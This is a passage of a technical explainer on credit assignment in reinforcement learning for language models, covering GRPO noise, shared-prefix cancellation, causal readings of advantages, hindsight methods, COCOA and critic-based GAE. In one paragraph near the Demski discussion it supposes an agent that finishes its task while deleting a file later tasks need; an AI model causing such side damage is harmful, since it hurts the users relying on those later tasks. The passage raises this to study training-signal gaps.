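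If all answers in a group get the same score, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. At a success rate of 50%, this happens in one out of every eight groups when each group has four answers. At 95%, it happens in about two thirds of groups with eight answers.

A small group is also a noisy estimate of the average. The variance of the push on the opener shows how much this costs:

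| Baseline | Variance per answer on the opener |
|---|---|
| None | 0.125 |
| RLOO, group of 2 | 0.125 |
| RLOO, group of 4 | 0.083 |
| RLOO, group of 16 | 0.067 |
| True average, 0.5 | 0.0625 |

With two answers, the noise in the estimated baseline cancels the entire benefit of subtracting it. With 16, sampling more answers for the same prompt would help little, and nearly all the remaining variance comes from the tokens themselves.

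### Does GRPO dilute the signal at important tokens?

Broadcast credit is often criticized for spreading a fixed amount of credit thinly over an answer. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) says that GRPO "dilutes" the learning signal at pivotal tokens. It claims that if only k of an answer's T tokens are responsible for the outcome, the signal at those tokens shrinks by a factor of k/T.

If we add 997 tokens that have no effect to the three-token example, the expected push on the method token stays at 0.15. The claim implies that it would fall to 0.0003, because only two of the 1,000 tokens matter. But the added tokens all have an advantage of zero, and the decomposition shows that other tokens' advantages drop out of the average anyway.

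Li and colleagues correctly point out that the one-step advantages add up to the final score minus the starting value. Their mistake seems to be treating this total as a budget that GRPO divides evenly among the tokens. GRPO gives each token the whole total, so the weights in an answer of T tokens add up to T times the budget. Some versions of GRPO do divide by the answer's length, but when answers are equally long this shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

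There is still something right about the criticism. The 997 useless tokens each get a random push, and a training step of limited size has to share its length between those pushes and the useful one. Wei and colleagues measure this with the cosine between the actual update and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For a batch of B rollouts they derive the approximation

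$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here c is the cosine for the average update, and it equals 1 for a method that is right on average. The noise scale ν is the variance of one rollout's update divided by the squared length of the average update.

Suppose we train the method token together with 10 useless tokens, each with its own parameter, and subtract 0.5 from the score. The noise scale is about 30, and a batch of 16 rollouts gives a cosine of about 0.59. With 1,000 useless tokens, the noise scale is about 2,800 and the cosine drops to 0.08. A batch of 2,800 rollouts would raise it to 0.71. No batch size would help if GRPO shrank the average signal, so the complaint should instead be that broadcast credit needs more rollouts to bring out the same signal.

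### How fast the noise grows with length

Jang's correction also deals with how noise grows in long answers. The variance of a sum of T terms has T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances, so it can grow with the square of the length in the worst case he gives, where all the terms vary together.

For a single bounded score, the worst case is milder. Wei and colleagues start from the fact that each token's gradient averages zero given its prefix. The gradients of two different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, by the same argument as for advantages, and the squared lengths simply add up. If the average squared gradient of each token is at most C, and the score always lies between −M and M, then

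$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \le C M^2\, T$$

If the final score is between 0 and 1, M is 1 and the variance grows at most linearly with length. Individual covariances can be positive, but their total cannot exceed this bound. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that the expected squared gradient grows "at least linearly" with length if the correlations between tokens are not negative. For fresh samples and a bounded score, it also grows at most linearly.

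Faster growth requires different conditions:

| Situation | Growth of the variance with length T |
|---|---|
| One final score in a fixed range | at most T |
| A separate random reward at every token, average subtracted | T² |
| Rewards at every token that all rise and fall together | up to T³ |

When each of T tokens earns an independent random reward, the variance of the total reward grows with T. That total multiplies the gradient of every token, so the variance of the gradient estimate grows as T². Reward-to-go halves this variance, but it still grows as T². The cubic bound is the general one for accumulated rewards, where M grows in proportion to T.

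Quadratic growth can also return when an earlier version of the policy generated the answers and the training rule doesn't correct for this, because token gradients no longer average zero. Suppose 100 tokens share one parameter, the current policy picks either option half the time, and the old one picked the first option 60% of the time. The average gradient is then 0.1 per token, or 10 over all 100 tokens. This contributes 100 to the squared gradient, compared with 24 from random variation.

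The number of tokens is a crude measure of noise. A choice between two options with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 has an average squared gradient of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for an even choice. About 25 such near-certain tokens add as much noise as one even choice, so a long passage of boilerplate adds less noise than its length suggests.

According to Zhang's survey, the total variance grows in proportion to the number of actions, which agrees with the bound, and the signal-to-noise ratio per action is "roughly 100× worse" with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward than with a single turn. The second claim holds only under certain assumptions. The variances of the turns' advantages must add up to the variance of the score, which is at most 0.25 for a pass-or-fail result. If 100 turns matter equally, each gets a hundredth of that variance, so its typical advantage is a tenth of what a single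 decisive turn would have. The noise in the weight stays about the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 times worse. Detecting the signal then takes 100 times as many rollouts, because the number needed grows with the square of that factor. If one turn decides the outcome and the other 99 are harmless, the ratio for that turn doesn't get worse.

Wei and colleagues found that GRPO's noise scale grew roughly linearly with episode length in two simulated control tasks, using about two million rollouts to estimate the true gradient. When they lengthened episodes from 5 to 200 actions, a factor of 40, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 (41 times) in balancing a pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 (28 times) in making an animal run. The networks were small, and each episode received one score at the end. The paper has no such measurement for a language model, and its formal bound doesn't cover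 GRPO's group average.

### When answers in a group begin the same way

The analysis so far treats each answer separately, but answers to the same prompt often share their opening words. When they do, the weights of several answers act on the same token after the same prefix.

If the four answers with GRPO weights +1, +1, −1 and −1 all begin with "Sure", that token receives a total weight of 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The cancellation is exact because the weights in a group always add up to zero, even when the numbers of right and wrong answers are unequal. With three right answers and one wrong one, for example, the weights are +0.577 three times and −1.732 once. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) shows the cancellation for a group of two but says that unequal numbers of right and wrong answers leave a small residual in larger groups, which can't be true for a prefix shared by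 the whole group.

*DaGRPO* (2025) treats this cancellation as a conflict between gradients that training should resolve. But when the whole group shares a prefix, zero is a sensible result, because the group contains no alternative to compare it with. The lack of an alternative also explains the factor 1 − 1/G. In groups of two, half of all groups contain two answers with the same method, and the method token gets no push from them. The other half contain one answer with method G and one with method B, so the average push is half of 0.15.

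If three answers begin with "Sure" and one with "Well", the cancellation is incomplete. "Sure" gets a total of −1 if the "Well" answer is correct and +1 if it is wrong. The opener has no effect on correctness, so both totals are equally likely, and the probability of "Sure" drifts at random from one update to the next. Nothing in the score counteracts this drift, although a KL penalty would.

Dividing by length breaks even the exact cancellation. The original GRPO objective, which *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) writes out in full, averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. A token in an answer of 100 tokens therefore gets a hundredth of the answer's weight. If the two correct answers have 100 tokens each and the two wrong ones have 200, their common prefix receives

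$$\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100} - \frac{1}{200} - \frac{1}{200} = +0.01$$

This is as large as the whole weight on a token that appears in only one of the correct answers. If the correct answers were the longer ones, the prefix would get −0.01 instead.

The residual can also contain bias. The number subtracted from each score is now divided by a length that depends on the tokens, so the baseline proof no longer holds. Suppose "Sure" and "Well" both lead to success half the time, but after "Sure" correct answers take 100 tokens and wrong ones 200, while after "Well" all answers take 150. If correct answers have a weight of +1 and wrong ones −1, then after dividing by length, "Sure" gets 0.0025 on average and "Well" gets 0. Training would favor "Sure" even though it doesn't make a correct answer more likely. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group avoids this, because every token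 then has the same divisor.

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes that a similar cancellation happens without identical prefixes. Tokens in different answers can push the model's parameters in similar directions, for instance because they are the same word or have similar internal representations. If those directions occur in both successful and failed answers, the opposite weights suppress them, leaving the directions that are more common in successful answers. As evidence, the paper compares GRPO with training only on correct answers, which mostly raised the probability of symbols and other template text. GRPO shifted the gains towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the favoured tokens caused the successes.

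*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that when answers share identical prefixes, GRPO gives the same update as a method that scores each shared stretch of text with the average final score of the answers that share it. That method is a process reward model because it scores the intermediate steps of an answer instead of only the result. Suppose three of the four answers use the good method and score 1, 1 and 0, and the fourth uses the bad method and scores 0. The group's average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so broadcast credit gives the good method a total of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The good method's average score is 2/3, which gives it a credit of (2/3 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1/3 in each of the three answers that share it, and the total is again 1.

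The theorem assumes that GRPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group and makes one update per batch. Under those conditions it is an identity, so it adds no information to broadcast credit. But it shows that the update compares prefixes whenever some answers in a group share a longer opening than the whole group does. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that only 12 of 6,700 groups of six answers had no such subset. However, an overlap of a few tokens is enough to count. The share of text inside overlapping prefixes was larger later in training, as the model's answers became more alike.

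They also see a defect in the hidden process rewards. In their example, six answers score 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the best one shares its first three tokens with the two that score 0. The three answers with this opening average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so GRPO makes the opening of the best answer less likely. It applies this penalty three times, once for each answer that contains the opening. Their modified version, λ-GRPO, divides each token's weight by the number of answers that share it.

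Whether this is a defect depends on the aim. The opening does lead to below-average scores under the current policy, and counting it three times reflects how often the policy uses it. An exact gradient of the expected score would reflect both facts. In one test, the small model GPT-2 made four left-or-right moves. The target path earned a reward of 1, all other paths with the same first move earned −1, and the remaining paths earned 0.7. If the model chooses evenly, the target's first move earns −0.75 on average, so even the exact gradient makes that move less likely. Standard GRPO sometimes produced the target path early on, but never in the last 50 steps, while λ-GRPO produced it 75% of the time. The modification probably helped because it departs from the gradient of the expected score, rather than because it estimates that gradient better.

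The comparison between prefixes also stops early in most answers. Once an answer has diverged from all the others in its group, there is no other score to average with its own, so the weight on every remaining token depends on the chance outcome of a single rollout.

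## In what sense is this credit not causal?

The credit from a single rollout isn't causal. When a rollout uses the bad method, B, and then gets the last step right, training rewards B, even though choosing B cut the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2. The average credit over many fresh rollouts does measure a causal effect, in the same way as a randomized trial, but it doesn't identify which token made a particular answer succeed.

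### A single rollout only records what came first

Reward-to-go relies only on the fact that a token can't affect rewards that arrived before it. When the only reward comes at the end, every token precedes it, so every token in a correct answer gets the same credit whether it helped, hurt or did nothing. Subtracting the average score still leaves all tokens in a rollout with equal credit, and a fifth of all rollouts, those with a lucky B or an unlucky G, still push the method token's probability in the wrong direction.

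### The average works like a randomized trial

Suppose a model often writes "Wait" when its draft contains a mistake, and that half of its drafts do.

| Draft so far | Chance of writing "Wait" | Success with "Wait" | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Contains a mistake | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

"Wait" helps after both kinds of draft, but answers with it succeed 47% of the time and answers without it 65%. Comparing only these two figures would wrongly suggest that the word does harm. The mistake in the draft is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the choice to write "Wait" and the outcome.

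The policy gradient avoids this error because it compares "Wait" with the other tokens that could have followed the same prefix. The prefix contains the whole draft, including everything that made the model more or less likely to write "Wait". Only the sampler's random draw also affects the choice, and it is independent of the draft's quality. On average, training therefore raises the probability of "Wait" after both kinds of draft.

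Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, make the link to causality explicit. They start from the standard statistical definition of a causal effect, which is the difference between the outcome of one treatment and the outcome that another treatment would have produced. With more than two possible actions, the definition leaves open which alternative to use, so they compare each action with what would normally have happened:

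$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s] = Q(s,a) - V(s) = A(s,a)$$

This is the one-step advantage. Pan and colleagues need no further causal methods because they consider only fully observable environments without confounders. Text that a model writes in one go meets both conditions.

The advantage compares a token with the model's normal behaviour, so a small advantage doesn't mean that the token is unimportant. If the model picks G with probability 0.99, the value before the method token is 0.794, and the advantage of G is only 0.006 because the model nearly always chooses it. The chance of success is still 0.6 higher after G than after B.

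A step's effect also depends on what the current model does next. A sound step can have a low average reward because the model can't yet finish the argument it opens. That average correctly measures the step's effect on this model's results, but it doesn't show whether the step is logically sound.

Pan and colleagues prove that the advantage depends on later behaviour only up to the point where the action stops affecting the expected rewards. In one of their examples, each choice earns 1 or 0 immediately and has no effect on later choices. The advantage therefore depends only on the current choice, although the expected total reward still changes whenever the learner changes its later behaviour. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, advantages also changed less between training updates than expected returns did.

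They warn that advantages can be unstable in "tree-like" environments, where different actions lead to completely different branches. Text is tree-like, since two different prefixes never merge, but their condition concerns expected scores rather than the prefixes themselves. "Sure" and "Well" lead to different texts with the same expected score, so their advantages stay at zero while the model learns better methods. By contrast, the advantage of one proof strategy over another can change whenever the model gets better at either, so the credit for the most consequential choices is also the most likely to become outdated.

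### Which token caused this particular success?

If the problem is so easy that the last step is always correct, whichever method the model picks, then every prefix has a value of 1 and every token has an advantage of 0. When the model picks G, it uses G throughout the calculation that produces the right answer, but G gets no credit because B would have worked too.

Pignatelli and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent's first move alone decides whether it wins. Its later moves are all optimal, but so are the alternatives, and none of these later moves contributes to the win. They conclude that credit measures how necessary an action was for the outcome, not only whether it belongs to an optimal policy. Someone who wants to know how an answer came about may reasonably want information that advantages don't provide, such as which steps its argument depends on.

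Even necessity is hard to establish for a single answer. Suppose the model picked G in the original example and got the last step right. Whether it would also have succeeded with B depends on what we assume about the randomness in the last step. Say a random number between 0 and 1 decides that step, and the step after G is correct if the number is below 0.8.

| Assumption about the last step after B | Chance that B would have failed in this case |
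|---|---|
| Same random number, correct if below 0.2 | 0.75 |
| New random number, correct with probability 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Same random number, correct if above 0.8 | 1 |

All three assumptions give a success rate of 0.8 after G and 0.2 after B, so the average effect of choosing G instead of B is 0.6 under each. No amount of ordinary sampling can tell them apart. A developer could fix the sampler's random numbers and rerun the answer with B, but the result would depend on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, which has nothing to do with how the model solves problems.

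This may explain why researchers disagree about whether advantages are causal. Pignatelli and colleagues call a measure causal only if it separates an action's own effect from fortunate circumstances, so they do not count the ordinary advantage. They see elements of causality in the distributional advantage, which measures how far an action changes the whole distribution of returns. In the example, this measure is about 0.19 for both G and B. It shows that both choices matter but not which one helps. Training requires that direction, which the average effect provides.

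### When the average stops being causal

The average has its causal meaning because the sampler chose the token at random given the recorded prefix. Other data may not have this property. Zhang sets out the conditions in terms of a general comparison:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid z\big], \qquad a' \sim q$$

Here z is the complete state just before the choice, a is the action taken, and q is the chosen source of alternatives. A τ with a superscript is a rollout that continues from that action. If q is the current policy and the same policy generates the rest of the rollout, Δ is the one-step advantage, which is 0.3 for G. If the alternative is always B, Δ for G is 0.6.

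Zhang's first proposition is that an experimenter can measure Δ by saving the state before the choice, restoring it to continue once with the original action and once with an alternative, and averaging the difference in scores over many repetitions. The estimate is right on average if both branches start from the same state and both actions are possible there. The branches must also share the same rules for continuing, stopping point, verifier and treatment of randomness. Reusing random numbers across the two branches can make the estimate less noisy without changing the quantity measured.

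This nearly restates the definition of a controlled experiment, but the conditions are a useful checklist. Changing the continuation policy or verifier changes the quantity being estimated. For text written in one go, reusing the saved prefix nearly restores the state, although feeding the same text back into a model can introduce small numerical differences. For an agent, the experimenter must also restore files, databases and web sessions.

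The second proposition shows what can go wrong without this. Zhang states it in symbols, and a support desk makes a convenient illustration. An operator can restart a server or wait. A warning light, which the log doesn't record, is on half the time. The operator restarts the server exactly when the light is on, and the log shows that every problem was solved. Two different worlds would produce this log:

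| | Restart, light on | Wait, light on | Restart, light off | Wait, light off | Average effect of restarting instead of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| World 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

In both worlds, the operator always restarted when the light was on and waited when it was off, and both choices succeeded. The logs are therefore identical, even though the effect of restarting is positive in one world and negative in the other. More entries of the same kind would not help distinguish the two worlds.

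Zhang concludes that hidden state makes causal credit impossible to identify from text, rather than merely noisier, but the example supports this only when the operator can see the light. A language model that reads only the log can't match its choices to the light. It would sometimes restart with the light off and sometimes wait with it on, so we could soon tell from its average scores which world it was in. Fresh rollouts therefore still measure a causal effect when part of the environment is hidden, though that effect is an average over the hidden possibilities. The problem arises when whoever chose the action knew more than the log records, or when a replay restores the text but not the server's state.

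For logged data, Zhang requires two standard conditions. Exchangeability means that, given the recorded state, the choice was unrelated to how well each option would have worked. Human-written solutions probably violate this, because people choose methods they know how to finish. Positivity means that every option in the comparison had some chance of being chosen. If a sampler keeps only the most likely tokens, its rollouts contain no information about what would have followed the others.

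Old rollouts from the same model can meet both conditions, but they measure effects under the old model's continuations. Filtering the rollouts can also hide a difference between G and B. If a developer keeps only correct answers, both appear to succeed every time. The same conditions matter for preference pairs collected in advance.

Zhang grades causal claims by the evidence behind them. Experiments from a restored state rank highest, followed by logged comparisons with defensible assumptions, simulations by a learned model, and predictors such as critics and language-model judges. A method can be useful at any grade. Of the 42 papers on credit assignment that Zhang checked in full, 19 proposed mechanisms for dealing with limited replay and 10 proposed mechanisms for dealing with partly hidden state.

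### Hindsight credit assignment

The average effect is causal, but single rollouts are noisy. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) reduces some of this noise by estimating how likely each action was given that the agent succeeded, rather than how likely success is after each action. If knowing the outcome doesn't change the probability of an action, the action was irrelevant to the outcome.

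Write h(a | s, R) for the probability that the policy chose a at prefix s, given that the final score was R. The advantage is then

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, R)}\right) R\right]$$

where the average runs over rollouts that continue from s with action a. In the three-token example, the model picks G with probability 0.5, but 80% of correct answers contain G. A correct answer with G therefore gives the method token a weight of 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. Four in five rollouts with G are correct and the rest score 0, so the average weight is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, which is G's advantage.

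Only 20% of correct answers contain B, so a success with B gets a weight of 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5. Ordinary training would make B more likely after such a success, but this rule makes it less likely. One in five rollouts with B succeeds, so the average over rollouts with B is −0.3, which is again the true advantage.

Half of correct answers begin with "Sure", the same share as among all answers. The ratio of the two shares is 1, so the opener's weight is exactly zero on every rollout, which subtracting an average score can't achieve.

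We still can't tell from the rule what caused one particular success. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the factor in brackets as an action's impact when later decisions and luck stay the same. For G, the factor of 0.375 matches that description only under one of the assumptions in the table on luck. If we replace G with a new draw from the policy, half the time we draw G again and the answer still succeeds. The other half we draw B, which fails with probability 0.75 if its success requires the same random number to be below 0.2. The overall chance of failure is therefore 0.375. Under the other two assumptions it would be 0.4 or 0.5.

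The formula also requires every action to be compatible with every score that the policy can obtain from that prefix. With pass-or-fail scores, the last step breaks this condition, because a wrong last step can never lead to a score of 1. After G, a wrong last step has a true advantage of −0.8, but the formula gives it an advantage of 0 because its score is always 0.

The expected push away from a fatal token (one after which success is impossible) is the correct push multiplied by the token's probability. The rule is therefore weakest against rare fatal mistakes. A wrong last step after G has probability 0.2, so it gets a fifth of the correct push. A fatal mistake that the model makes 1% of the time would get only a hundredth.

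Harutyunyan and colleagues also propose a version that conditions on later states instead of the return. They tested both versions on small artificial tasks, averaging results over 100 runs. In one task, each step offered a choice between a shortcut to the goal and a longer path, and conditioning on states shifted the policy towards the shortcut faster than ordinary methods. In another, only the first choice mattered, and random rewards arrived between that choice and its effect. Conditioning on states performed best under this noise, while conditioning on the return did about as well as the standard method.

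In those experiments, a second model learned h while the policy was changing. Schubert (2022), in the master's thesis *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, extended the tasks and found that the learned h did not adapt quickly enough as the policy changed. With a perfect h, the method clearly beat the standard one on every task. Extra training data from a different policy could make the learned h worse, but giving the second model the policy's current probabilities as a starting point helped.

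### Counterfactual contribution analysis

Conditioning on later states fails for text because the later states contain the earlier tokens. The final text of an answer that begins with "Sure" contains the word "Sure", so anyone who sees the text knows which opener the model chose, and that opener appears essential for reaching the text. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proves that if every sequence of actions leads to its own state, a slightly simplified form of the state-based method is identical to REINFORCE, so every token again gets the whole final score.

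Their alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward itself, or on the features of the situation that produced it. The contribution of action a to a rewarding outcome u is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

For a correct answer, this is 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6 for G, 0.2/0.5 − 1 = −0.6 for B, and 0 for either opener. COCOA then updates every action available at the prefix, including those the model didn't choose. A correct answer therefore makes G more likely by the same amount whether the model used G or B.

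The table compares the rules, assuming we know the exact probabilities. The pushes use the same parameter z as before, and the opener has its own similar parameter.

| Rule | Average push on method | Variance | Average push on opener | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, or hindsight from the final text | 0.15 | 0.1025 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Final score − 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Hindsight from the final score | 0.15 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |
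| COCOA | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0 |

Hindsight credit based on the final score removes all noise from the opener but is slightly noisier on the method token than subtracting 0.5. The rare successes with B carry a large weight of −1.5, and failures contribute no update. COCOA is less noisy on both tokens. It also treats an action's immediate reward in the ordinary way, so it avoids the bias against learning from a wrong last step.

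Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA in a simulated corridor where an agent can pick up a key, then collects apples of varying value, and then opens a door to a treasure if it has the key. With 100 steps between key and door and exact probabilities, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, while both versions of hindsight credit assignment did barely better than REINFORCE. The state records whether the agent holds the key, so the state-based version assigned credit or blame for every apple to picking up the key. COCOA also did best when neural networks had to learn the probabilities.

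A pass-or-fail verifier suits COCOA because all correct answers count as the same outcome. Meulemans and colleagues prove that conditioning on the reward gives the least noise of the options they consider, in a simplified setting where rewards occur only at the end and training changes only the first decision. A reward model, however, may give nearly every answer a different score, such as 2.381 or 2.382. The old problem then returns because the exact score identifies the answer. Meulemans and colleagues suggest treating such rewards as slightly random, so that several answers could have produced the same one.

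Both methods replace one difficult estimate with another. By Bayes' rule, for a pass-or-fail score,

$$\frac{p(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

so anyone who knows the hindsight probabilities also knows by what factor each token changes the chance of success. We could fill in the table only because we already knew the values. With a language model, some other model has to learn these probabilities for a large vocabulary, after prefixes that almost never repeat. Showing the model the correct answer and scoring its tokens again is one way to approximate them. Harutyunyan and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues tested their methods only on small simulated tasks, which leaves open how accurate such estimates would be for text.

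### Does credit assignment need a model?

In his essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that learning to act depends on learning to predict. A system that predicts the next word can use the actual word to correct its prediction. But the result of a system's actions doesn't show which of them mattered, or what the alternatives would have achieved. Demski calls this the gradient gap and argues that learners close it with a model, such as a critic that predicts future rewards. A company, for example, can respond sensibly to falling profits because it already understands how its products and costs affect them.

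Readers replied in the comments that policy gradient methods learn without any such model. These methods reward every action that came before a success, including the bad ones, and the mistaken rewards and punishments average out. Demski revised the essay to include this reply. He accepts that the method follows the gradient on average, with more noise, but suspects that it works only if the learner encounters the same situation repeatedly.

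The reply is correct for a model that answers separate prompts, but the wrong pushes "average out" only for the opener, where those in one direction cancel those in the other. For the method token, the wrong pushes all favor B, because they come from lucky successes with B and unlucky failures with G. The correct pushes outnumber them. With 0.5 subtracted from the score, eight rollouts in ten push towards G and two push equally hard towards B.

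Demski's worry about repetition has less force here, because the trainer can return to the same prompt repeatedly. Individual long prefixes hardly ever repeat, but an unbiased gradient requires fresh samples from the current policy and each answer's own score, not repeated prefixes.

His broader point still holds. He regards dividing experience into separate episodes as itself a simple model, because it fixes in advance which rewards can be credited to which actions. That assumption is true for a single mathematical answer, because the verifier's score depends only on the answer. To assign credit more precisely than the noisy average does, such as by giving the opener zero credit in every rollout, a trainer needs information about what other tokens would have led to. A critic or a hindsight model can predict this, and extra rollouts from the same prefix can measure it.

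Agents can break the assumption that one episode doesn't affect another. Suppose an agent completes its task but deletes a file that later tasks need. The deletion gets some of the credit for the success, while the failures it causes count only against tokens in later episodes. Running more episodes doesn't correct this, because the score of the episode with the deletion never includes the damage.

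## What does a learned critic add, and where does it fail?

If a critic predicted the value of every prefix exactly, the trainer could weight each token by its own one-step advantage, without noise from the other tokens. But a real critic has to learn from the same final scores that make credit assignment hard. In the most direct test so far, a critic could barely pick out the best of five possible next steps.

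### How PPO trains its critic

Developers usually build the critic from a copy of a language model they already have, either the policy before reinforcement learning or the reward model. They give it an output layer that returns a single number for each prefix. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) report in *VinePPO* that the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 gigabytes of memory during training, which doubles PPO's memory use.

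In each round of PPO, the policy generates a batch of answers and a verifier or reward model scores them. The critic predicts a value for every prefix in those answers, and the trainer combines the predictions and scores into one weight per token. PPO multiplies this weight by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. With a common setting, raising the probability of a positively weighted token by more than 20% doesn't increase the PPO objective any further.

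The trainer also updates the critic, by reducing the squared gap between its predictions and the scores:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2\Big]$$

Here φ is the critic's parameters, V̂ is its prediction, and G_t is the reward-to-go, which equals the final score when the reward is terminal. In the three-token example, rollouts that begin with the good method, G, score 1 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, so the true value after G is 0.8. The critic sees only the individual scores. A prediction v has an average squared error of 0.8(1 − v)² + 0.2v², which is smallest at v = 0.8, so minimizing the loss moves the prediction towards the true value.

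Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use the critic to compute the weights before training it on the current batch. If the critic trained first and memorized the batch, it would predict 1 at every prefix of a correct answer and 0 at every prefix of a wrong one. No token would then appear to change the chance of success, so the policy would learn nothing.

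### Generalized advantage estimation

The simplest way to use a critic is to take the change in its prediction when the model adds a token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The reward r_t is zero until the last token, where the score R(y) replaces the next prediction, so δ_T = R(y) − V̂(s_T). With a perfect critic, δ_t is the one-step advantage. The formula bootstraps by using the critic's prediction after token t in place of the answer's actual score.

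A trainer can also wait longer before relying on the critic. Adding up k successive changes cancels the predictions in between, so before the end of the answer

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1} = \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

If k reaches the end of the answer, the sum is R(y) − V̂(s_t). Schulman and colleagues take a weighted average of the estimates for every k, in which each weight is λ times the one before:

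$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\big(\hat A_t^{(1)} + \lambda \hat A_t^{(2)} + \lambda^2 \hat A_t^{(3)} + \dots\big)$$

The change δ_{t+l} is part of every estimate that looks more than l tokens ahead. Its total weight is therefore (1 − λ)(λ^l + λ^{l+1} + …) = λ^l, and the average reduces to

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

This is generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. At λ = 0 the weight is the immediate change in the critic's prediction, and at λ = 1 it is the final score minus the prediction before the token. The original formula also has a discount γ, which is 1 for most text. Both parameters shrink distant terms, but Schulman and colleagues note that a discount below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, while a λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate.

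### Luck before and after a token

In one rollout, the model writes "Sure", picks the bad method, B, and then gets the last step right, for a final score of 1. A perfect critic predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.5 after "Sure" and 0.2 after B. The changes are 0 for "Sure", −0.3 for B and +0.8 for the last step.

| λ | Weight on "Sure" | Weight on B | Weight on the correct last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
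| 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

At λ = 1, the critic only provides a baseline that varies with the prefix. Subtracting the prefix's value removes all luck from before the token. Suppose the model adds a full stop after the last step, when the answer is already right or wrong. With a perfect critic, the full stop gets a weight of 0. If we instead subtract the prompt's average score of 0.5, it gets +0.5 or −0.5.

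At λ = 1, a token's weight still includes the luck that comes after it, which is why B gets 0.5. Bootstrapping removes this luck by using the critic's prediction after B, which averages over everything that could follow. At λ = 0.95, a common default, most of the later luck remains in such a short answer. B gets −0.3 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.46, so this rollout reinforces the bad choice even with a perfect critic. B's weight is negative only when λ is below 0.375.

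With a perfect critic, the average push on the method token over many rollouts is correct at any fixed λ. The variance of the push falls from 0.04 at λ = 1 to 0.036 at λ = 0.95 and 0 at λ = 0.

The same λ reduces the effect of the last step's luck much more in a longer answer. If the last step comes 20 or more tokens after the method, λ = 0.95 shrinks that effect enough for B to get a negative weight. With 100 neutral tokens in between, B's weight is about −0.296, close to its true advantage of −0.3.

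### What the critic's errors do

Now suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at every prefix. At λ = 0, the method token always gets a weight of 0, and the model never learns to prefer G. At λ = 0.95, the final score still contributes directly to the method token's weight, but with 100 tokens in between, that contribution is multiplied by only about 0.006. With 1,000 tokens in between, the factor is about 5 × 10⁻²³. A low λ therefore shrinks the useful signal along with the effects of later luck, and relies on the critic's prediction to change right after the token that affected the score.

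We can write the effect of the critic's errors exactly. Let e(s) be the prediction minus the true value of prefix s. Substituting this into the formula for GAE gives

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l A_{t+l} \;-\; e(s_t) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} e(s_{t+l})$$

The first term is what a perfect critic would give. The second depends only on the prefix before the token, so it drops out of the average gradient like any other baseline. The third contains errors at later prefixes, which can depend on the sampled token. This term causes the bias and vanishes at λ = 1. In the example with the constant critic and λ = 0, the error after B is +0.3, which exactly cancels B's true advantage.

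Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, claim that using an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient, whatever the value of λ. A constant critic is a counterexample. In their derivation, they correctly drop the prediction before the token but overlook the predictions at later prefixes, which remain in the estimate.

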